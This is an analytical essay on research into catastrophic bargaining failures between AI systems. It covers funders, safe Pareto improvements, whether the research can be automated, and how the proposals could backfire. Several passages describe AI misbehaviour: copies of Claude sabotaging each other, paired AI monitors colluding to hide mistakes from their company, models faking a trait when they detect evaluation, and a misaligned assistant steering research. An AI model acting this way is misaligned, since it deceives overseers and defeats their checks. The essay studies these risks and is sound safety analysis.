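The Center on Long-Term Risk planned two main streams of research for 2026. One studies the personas that language models adopt, especially malicious ones, and the other develops proposals on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) for AI companies. It also planned some work on when such interventions would be safe to carry out. It sought $400,000 to fund this work and keep twelve months of reserves. The money would pay for computing, a community coordinator, one to three researchers on personas and one on the timing and safety of interventions. None of these posts was specifically for work on SPIs,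 the stream closest to bargaining.

Enough people seem to want to enter the field. The Center received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship but took only four fellows so that it could supervise them well.

### How the priorities narrowed

Clifton's 2020 agenda covered a broad range of questions, including which distributions of power are safest, how AI systems might make credible commitments, and whether theories about ideal reasoners apply to real systems.

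By 2024, measurement had become more prominent. The Cooperative AI Foundation was already funding a $450,000 project at the University of Washington and Berkeley to build a benchmark of language models' cooperative abilities, including negotiation. In 2024 it granted $347,424 to a University of Michigan project on standard measures of how cooperative AI agents are. The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating the abilities and tendencies that matter for cooperation.

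The Center on Long-Term Risk considered moving in the same direction. Its *2025 Plans* set out three candidates for its main experimental agenda: personas, interactions between several agents (including how they negotiate), and AI assistants for strategy research. The center wanted a subject that people at AI companies would recognise as useful, so that it could build a reputation and work with them, and it chose personas. SPIs became a main subject of its conceptual work, and its April 2026 agenda is about keeping them possible.

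The choice has brought the Center some of the attention it wanted, since OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up its joint work on emergent misalignment. Research on personas also bears on bargaining, because spite is one of the traits a model might acquire. But the choice also meant that the Center did not make negotiation its main experimental subject. Its planned tests for harmful commitments would bring back some work on negotiation.

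### The Cooperative AI Foundation and the university groups

The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was one of the foundation's prospective trustees at the time but isn't on the present board. The board includes Dafoe and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Clifton, now a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation lists eleven staff, about half of them in research roles.

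The Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of twelve grants by December 2024, worth about $3.1 million in total. The grants cover subjects as varied as voting methods, the emergence of norms, and how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). The two closest to bargaining went to the Washington and Berkeley project and to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which received $500,000. Together they make up about 30 percent of the total.

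Conitzer leads the Carnegie Mellon lab, which tries to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents. Oesterheld, his co-author on the first SPI paper, has also worked at Carnegie Mellon. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its grant to the lab, it said the Center on Emerging Risk Research would provide another $3 million. The foundation also gave £166,370 to Jakob Foerster's Oxford group, which studies how agents can take account of each other's learning.

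Some later grants are closer to the subject but small. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave a researcher at Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor, about $67,000, to find ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 kronor, about $39,000, to study how interactions between AI agents could endanger international security.

Much of this money comes from Macroscopic Ventures, which, under its present or former name, endowed the foundation and provided most of the Carnegie Mellon lab's announced funding. The foundation in turn gave the Center on Long-Term Risk its grant to study spite. Taylor, the named lead on that grant, left the Center the same year. The field is so small that losing one funder or researcher can set it back a lot.

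Interest is growing faster than this support. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 doctoral fellowships, 35 percent more than the year before, and chose 14 people, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers fellows up to $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants, but no tuition or living stipend.

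The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) intends to expand. It appointed its first chief executive in September 2026, and its chair, Gillian Hadfield, called this the moment to "accelerate and scale its efforts" (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much the foundation's earlier spending achieved. The foundation said in 2025 that many of its projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects (CAIF, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, 2025).

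### Where conflict fits among multi-agent risks

The foundation's best-known publication is the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which has 44 contributors. It sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing between sellers' algorithms.

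The report also lists seven factors that make failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and security weaknesses.

Conflict in this sense is broader than bargaining failure, since it includes the collapse of a shared fishery even if nobody negotiated over the fish. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 language models managed fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. The report discusses bargaining under the topic of unequal information, and threats and mistaken commitments under the topic of commitment and trust. Five of its thirteen case studies involve conflict, including a simulated crisis in which language models playing eight countries escalated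 from a neutral start.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse because they arise from the agents' goals. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side for an ambulance. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both drivers had the goal of letting the ambulance through, so a short message could have solved the problem, but a message may not be enough when agents have different goals.

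### The call for up to $10 million

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA opened a joint $10 million call for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes two tiers of grants, one of up to $300,000 and one of up to $1 million. The full $10 million would fund 10 projects at the upper limit or about 33 at the lower one.

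The money is for four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to deal with each other, and oversight of deployed agents. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the last three into thirteen topics, two of which are close to bargaining. One covers reputation, accountability, and ways to resolve disputes and renegotiate when agreements break down. The other covers credible commitments, including mutually conditional ones, and defences against threats. If the funders split the money evenly among the thirteen topics, these two would get about $1.5 million. This is only a rough guide, because the funders have set no such quotas and especially want test environments.

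Schmidt Sciences rules out purely conceptual work, simple games without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, and training that makes individual agents more cooperative if researchers test it only on single agents or pairs. Much of the theory of SPIs would therefore need a technical application to qualify. A project like the one by Stastny and colleagues, who trained small agents to handle different norms and tested them in pairs, would probably not qualify.

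These limits make sense for a programme about millions of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives a sudden flurry of economic activity as an example of what might go wrong. But a catastrophic bargaining failure may need only two parties, such as rival governments whose AI systems have each committed to a demand.

Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to announce the recipients in autumn 2026. They don't appear to have named any by early December.

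### What companies and international experts list as priorities

Google DeepMind is the AI company most visibly involved. It helps fund the call, and seven of the 44 contributors to the report by Hammond and colleagues worked there, some part-time. But it says it spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists risks from many interacting agents under "Miscellaneous", alongside methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Anthropic warns that systems of aligned agents can still fail through poor coordination, and suggests learning rules or incentives to prevent this. The list isn't a record of Anthropic's own projects, and the company has since run the experiment in which three copies of Claude sabotaged each other's work. Anthropic's interest has clearly grown, but neither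 its list nor Google DeepMind's announcement describes a team working specifically on catastrophic bargaining failure.

International experts have also begun to treat groups of agents as a separate subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, but the contributors consider practice in this area less mature than in some others. For agents in the economy, the summary for policymakers lists priorities such as confining agents to controlled environments, defending them against hidden instructions, testing groups of agents under attack and tracing who did what. These measures would make agents more reliable and secure, but wouldn't help two such agents choose between incompatible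 ideas of a fair deal.

### Counting narrowly and counting broadly

The field is tiny if it includes only people who work mainly on catastrophic bargaining failures between powerful AI systems. Four of its central papers have just six authors among them. Oesterheld wrote two theoretical papers on SPIs with Sauerberg and one with Conitzer, and DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote the fourth. These six aren't the whole field, and other people have worked on surrogate goals and commitment races.

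The problem looks less neglected if related work is counted. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme alone has nearly £50 million (roughly $65 million) for infrastructure that lets AI agents coordinate securely. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the first teams are working on sealed hardware for agents, the security of agent protocols, and models that produce checkable proofs along with their answers. The Foresight Institute offers grants for agents that can negotiate and enforce mutually beneficial agreements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a University of Toronto study of how punishment regulates groups of language models. Economists have studied bargaining for decades, and companies that sell AI agents are improving the agents' negotiating skills.

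If 1 percent of the combined funding for ARIA's programme and the $10 million call helped prevent catastrophic bargaining failure, that would be about $750,000, nearly twice what the Center on Long-Term Risk set out to raise. Someone who counts only the specialists could therefore greatly underestimate the relevant work.

However, the broader work helps more with some causes of conflict than with others. Checkable proofs and sealed hardware could help AI systems reveal private information and keep promises, but they do much less to prevent miscoordination. Few people are working out what should happen when powerful AI systems have already committed to incompatible demands, so that part of the problem looks neglected on either count.

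### What markets are likely to fix

Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent everyday bargaining failures. If a company sells a purchasing agent that often walks away from good deals, its customers lose money and switch to another product. An agent that handles a million deals a day and fails in one of every thousand produces 1,000 failures a day for engineers to study. The strongest models that Liang and Xu tested always reached a deal, which is consistent with ordinary development improving this kind of bargaining without charitable funding.

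The funders of the $10 million call accept part of this argument. They expect market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and want to fund work on the rest. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks reviewers to consider whether companies are unlikely to solve a project's problem because of a failure of markets, coordination or incentives. The foundation is also unlikely to award its ordinary grants to research that aims at commercially valuable results.

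Rare and irreversible failures are different because they give developers little to learn from. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 million a year, $10 on each of a million deals, by making its negotiating agent tougher. The change also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a clash that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, ten times the gain. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, and the tougher agent looks profitable. The company would see the extra revenue within weeks and could run the agent for decades without seeing the clash.

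AI agents could learn the wrong habits from succeeding in everyday trade. An agent that holds out until the last minute there risks one lost sale, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Courts can settle many of the remaining disputes. Two governments in a crisis may have no court and no other partner to turn to, so the same habit could start a war.

Developers can learn about rare disasters from near misses and smaller conflicts, provided that they look for them and that large conflicts have similar causes. The Cuban Missile Crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up their hotline, and Anthropic designed its experiment with three copies of Claude after noticing similar behaviour in real use. Learning this way is hardest for commitments that no existing agent can make, because there are no near misses to study yet.

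Market adoption may also settle some questions before anyone has studied them. Schmidt Sciences warns that protocols such as A2A tend to put usefulness ahead of security and become hard to replace once many companies depend on them. Through its call, it therefore funds work to test and strengthen existing infrastructure, which it considers more tractable than replacing it. If a widely used protocol lets agents make binding demands but has no way to handle conflicts between those demands, companies may have little reason to fix this while their agents do only routine tasks such as buying office supplies.

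## Whether research done now can help, and whether it could do harm

Even a neglected problem may not be worth working on yet. AI assistants might soon do the research much faster, developers of powerful systems might ignore the results, and a project that works as intended might still make the world more dangerous.

### Leaving the research to AI assistants

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, one such system would do two and a half years of work in a month, and a company can run many copies. Money spent on bargaining theory today may therefore buy results that will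 soon cost very little.

AI agents already do some safety research well. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had them look for ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception. Their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But these agents could measure their progress with benchmarks.

Help from AI assistants could also arrive too late. Suppose a company lets its agents make binding demands in March, and assistants become good enough to see the danger in June. Research finished by February could prevent a mistake that no later research can undo. If the assistants come first, the same research saves only a few weeks. Forethought wants people to study such challenges early partly so that they have less to learn when they need to decide.

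The views that the first assistants start with may matter too. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in its April 2026 agenda that AI systems' attitudes to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, don't correct themselves. For example, one system might treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar system will choose, which gives it a reason to cooperate with that system, while another might reject this reasoning. Each can judge by its own standard that it has chosen well, so experience alone won't make them agree. If early systems help to train later ones, the later systems' willingness to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) could depend on views that developers instilled without noticing.

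### Why conceptual work is harder to check than mathematics

AI's record in mathematics is a good reason to expect capable research assistants soon. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

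In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Writing before that proof appeared, they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question that isn't conceptual. One of their examples of a conceptual question is what makes an equilibrium good or fair when a game has several, which is the question A and B face when they divide 100 units.

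A proof checker could confirm that the guaranteed minimum proved by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé follows from their assumptions, but it couldn't establish whether a real rival would respond to a fallback offer by bargaining harder, which is the weakness Finnveden noticed in their published program. An assistant could therefore prove many theorems about SPIs that rely on an assumption no real rival satisfies.

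In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether it improves a single number, and ordinary science and mathematics by experiments and proofs. In conceptual research they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and he considers humanity's record of reaching consensus this way much weaker. He recommends automating the checkable work first, then using it to test methods for evaluating the rest. Bargaining research has plenty of checkable work to start with, such as running negotiations between models and proving theorems.

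Mistakes in the remaining work could be hard to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that training a model to win human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of a model also tend to share blind spots. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it in 0.1 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but could all miss it in 10 percent of cases if they are copies with the same blind spot.

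In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Bargaining research can't rely on this, because nobody can start a war to test a theory of commitment. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in alignment research.

Cooper and colleagues tried to measure this kind of judgement. They collected 951 critiques of 442 positions, and human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1. The experts could often agree about an argument without settling the larger dispute. For example, four of them gave one critique of approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35.

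Another example is an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts' scores were low because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which declares her beliefs true.

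Cooper and colleagues also compared how models and their main human rater ranked critiques of the same position, counting larger mistakes more heavily. Random rankings had an error of 0.173, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.158 and GPT-5 0.080. More capable models judged arguments better, although some of the gain may come from recognising the style of good critiques. Extended reasoning rarely helped. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error only from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that training on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

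All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that is good at mathematics also has good judgement about bargaining. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai expects that even aligned AI systems will by default be too weak at philosophical reasoning to guide people safely through the transition to more powerful AI.

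### Preparing the assistants

The Center on Long-Term Risk is building a benchmark to learn which parts of SPI research it can delegate to AI models. The tasks include spotting where a document confuses two ideas, telling important objections from ones that only sound plausible, and proving results in formal models. Some tasks require the AI model to reproduce work the Center hasn't published, such as finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims, so that it can't recall the answer. The Center wants to know which tasks an AI model can do alone and, for the others, at what points it should consult a person.

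In April 2026, the Center's informal impression was that models mostly reason poorly about SPIs. According to its agenda, models already help with some conceptual tasks, and the number of such tasks might grow quickly. To prepare, researchers plan to collect arguments that look compelling but contain subtle flaws, and to write well-defined questions for AI assistants to answer.

In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk predicted that AI companies would put more effort into building AI research engineers than into building assistants for conceptual and strategic work. If so, a small organisation can help by preparing the material those assistants need. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect companies to neglect this work less: difficulties in evaluating research also hold back commercially valuable automation, so companies will want to solve them.

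The Center isn't very worried that a misaligned assistant would sabotage SPI research, because SPIs benefit all parties, including misaligned ones. That seems too reassuring, because parties can prefer different SPIs, and a misaligned assistant could steer the research towards one that favours systems like itself.

Delegation doesn't have to happen all at once. A Redwood Research author describes partial deference, in which people keep the decisions that AI systems handle badly and hand over the rest. The author tentatively gives AI systems a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a lead of perhaps a month, if they start out well. But starting out well includes having sound judgement in areas with little real-world feedback, which is the ability in doubt here.

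The Center's benchmark could help settle the dispute about timing. Most of the theory can wait if assistants find unpublished errors as reliably as specialists do before any company lets its agents make irrevocable commitments. If companies allow such commitments first, earlier research will have been worth much more. Writing the benchmark and warning developers about hasty commitments have to come early either way.

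### Whether the results would reach later systems

Research on today's models helps only if its findings also apply to later models. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) warns that fine-tuning may produce a shallow fix that covers only the situations developers can test. A dispute between systems that people no longer fully control would be very different from those situations.

Forethought is more hopeful about simple traits, such as a lack of spite, that appear fairly often under some kinds of training. Developers could look for training methods that produce the trait without much targeted correction. As a last resort, they could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that scores best, although a model might fake the trait if it can detect what they are looking for.

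The evidence on whether such traits last is mixed. Anthropic's result on a larger model is encouraging, but it concerns deception, and a model 4.5 times as large is a small increase compared with several generations of progress. As described earlier, language models can drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and reinforcement learning can turn cooperative models into exploitative ones.

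Researchers could test whether the effects of early training choices last through later training. They could train one group of models with scores that reward beating a rival and another with scores based only on each model's own results, then put both groups through the same long course of further training. If models in the first group were still more likely to harm a rival when doing so also hurt their own results, early training choices would matter. If the difference disappeared, developers would have to control the later stages as well.

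A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions, so new models don't make it obsolete. But no current system can read a rival's intentions and bind itself as completely as many of these theorems require. A future system that can might also work out the theorem without help. Publishing it now would still be useful if developers used it to design a commitment protocol, or if early systems learned about it before making commitments that prevented them from applying it.

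The research can also help only if someone with influence over training acts on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects many promising interventions to work through AI companies, the wider safety community and government AI safety institutes. The most encouraging precedent is inoculation prompting, which asks for bad behaviour during training so that a model is less likely to show it later. According to the Center's 2025 review, Anthropic found that this method prevents the wider misalignment that can develop when a model learns to cheat on its tasks.

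Inoculation prompting was simple to use and addressed a problem that developers could already see in their models. By contrast, a company that protects the option of using SPIs may never learn whether the effort mattered. So although the precedent shows that a small group can influence a large company, it is weaker evidence that a company would act to prevent a rare conflict years later.

Benchmarks spread more easily, because other researchers can run them for their own purposes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, used the dataset by Cooper and colleagues to compare models' judgement of arguments before and after training. The Center plans to keep its SPI benchmark internal for now, because training AI systems to do better at conceptual reasoning could also make them more capable in general. But while the benchmark stays internal, companies can't use it to improve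 their models.

Military planners are harder for researchers to reach than AI companies. If the worst disputes are between governments, changes to a commercial assistant may have no effect on a classified system. Working with AI companies would help most if governments build their systems from commercial models and keep the relevant traits during further training.

### Cooperation against people

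AI systems that cooperate better could also collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work. If both conceal each other's mistakes, each earns a reward of 10. If only one reports the other, the reporter earns 12 and the other gets nothing. If both report, each earns 5.

Each system does better by reporting whatever the other does, so the company learns about the mistakes. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which silence is the cooperative move. If the systems can make conditional commitments, each can commit to staying silent if the other does, and each then earns 10 instead of 5. The same kind of commitment that keeps rivals from fighting therefore lets these systems deceive the company about the mistakes.

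The word "Pareto" can obscure this danger, because an SPI leaves every party to the negotiation at least as well off but can still harm people outside it. Two companies' agents might replace a costly price war with an arrangement that both prefer but that makes customers pay far more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for a world with many AI systems is also weaker if the misaligned ones can unite against people and their allies.

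Some safeguards for bargaining would make collusion harder to detect. A sealed environment that deletes everything two systems said can protect a company's secrets, but it also destroys any evidence of collusion. Developers could instead keep records for an independent auditor, or allow binding agreements only in specified kinds of disputes. Either measure would make some useful agreements harder to reach.

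Whether research adds much to this danger depends partly on what AI systems could do without it. If very capable systems will learn to cooperate anyway, they will probably learn to collude too, and research will do little to help or harm. Tools that make collusion possible years earlier are more dangerous.

### Exploited systems and bad standards

A developer that makes its own system more conciliatory may prevent conflict but leave itself worse off. Suppose systems A and B split 100 units evenly in nine out of ten disputes and fight in the tenth, which leaves each with 20 on average. Each averages 47 units per dispute. A's developer then trains A to give way whenever B insists, and B learns to demand 60. The fights stop and the combined average rises from 94 to 100, but A's average falls to 40.

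A's developer may well refuse to make this change. If only the most careful companies make it, resources and influence will move to less careful ones. Developers could avoid this by changing their systems together, or by choosing methods that don't reduce a system's demands. SPIs have this advantage if the parties really keep their demands the same.

A shared norm could also lock in a bad standard. Suppose all systems use a slow procedure that leaves each side with 45 units, and someone invents a better one that would leave each with 50. A developer that switches alone gets 20, because its system can no longer complete negotiations with the others. The old procedure stays in use even though everyone would prefer the new one.

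The first standard could also reflect the interests of the few companies that wrote it. A rule that divides resources according to each party's computing power would be easy to apply, but it would leave very little for countries that have no advanced AI. People in those countries might have no way to change the rule once powerful systems depended on it. An expiry date would reduce this risk, although the companies that benefit from the rule would have a reason to oppose changing it.

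### When an intervention is robust

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a memo for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes two ways an intervention can fail, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would do more good than harm. It has implementation robustness if it does change the target that way, without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

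Increasing the number of agreements between AI systems isn't a reliably good goal, because some of those agreements would be collusion. Reducing the number of threats that are carried out is a better goal, since carrying out a threat harms the victim and usually leaves the threatener worse off too. But that number could also fall because victims gave in more often, which would be bad.

Surrogate goals have the more precise aim of making failed threats less harmful without changing how often anyone gives in. The main doubts are about implementation. A system might protect its surrogate goal too strongly and attract more threats. DiGiovanni gives complacency at AI companies as an example of how safety work can backfire. Such complacency could occur here if a company deployed a dangerous negotiator early because it expected SPIs to make any clash harmless.

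The Center on Long-Term Risk calls its work on these problems "strategic readiness". It studies how interventions could backfire and which real-world developments would show when to use them. Its 2025 review mentions new work on when promoting SPIs might undermine them. But much of the research isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how well it addresses the objections.

A more general doubt is that nobody can estimate the long-run effects well enough to know whether an intervention helps. Suppose a commitment tool lowers the chance of catastrophic conflict by half a percentage point. By enabling collusion, it might also raise the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by anywhere from zero to one percentage point. The net effect is somewhere between half a point of benefit and half a point of harm. The midpoint is zero, but no evidence shows that it is the best estimate. The tool may also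 have important effects that nobody has thought of, and there is no reason to assume that these cancel out.

This doubt is serious, but it doesn't favour waiting, because companies will go on training and deploying agents in the meantime, and nobody can predict the long-run effects of that either. It is a better reason to choose interventions that developers could reverse and whose harms would appear early. Tests can help identify the more immediate harms. For example, an experiment on contracts between agents could include a customer or supervisor who loses when the agents collude, and measure that loss as well as the agents' gains.

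### How the proposals compare

The main proposals have different strengths. The table lists removing rewards for harming rivals separately from training for different standards of fairness, because a developer can do one without the other.

| Proposal | Reason to start now | Who has to act | Main way it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bargaining norms | Developers know less now about who would gain | Most leading developers | A bad standard becomes hard to replace |
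| Training for different standards of fairness | Early training may shape later habits | One developer, possibly at its own expense | Tougher rivals exploit the system |
| Removing rewards for harming rivals | Early traits may last | One developer, often cheaply | Rivals expect less resistance and demand more |
| Transparency and commitment tools | Early designs may become hard to change | Both sides of a dispute, and the makers of the tools | Threats and collusion become easier |
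| Safe Pareto improvements | Early commitments may rule them out | Usually both sides, though one can adopt a surrogate goal | Parties demand more because a clash costs less |

Removing rewards for harming rivals does well on all three questions. A company can start without its competitors' agreement, and little is lost if later training erases the effect. But the change doesn't help when two systems that aren't inclined to harm each other still commit to incompatible demands.

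SPIs deal with that case directly, but they need more of the preparation that assistants could eventually do. Much of the theory can wait until assistants can help with it. The work needed now is keeping the option of using SPIs open. This requires little from companies, so it is easier to justify today than a campaign to build SPIs into current models.

The case for starting early is strongest for shared norms, because developers will find it harder to agree once they know whom each rule favours. But shared norms also need the most cooperation between companies, and bad ones could do the most lasting damage. A narrow agreement on emergency procedures, with an expiry date, would keep part of the benefit and limit the damage.

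Companies and funders are already building transparency and commitment tools, so a small research group would probably add little by building another. It could do more by testing whether the existing tools can be used for extortion or collusion before many agents depend on them.
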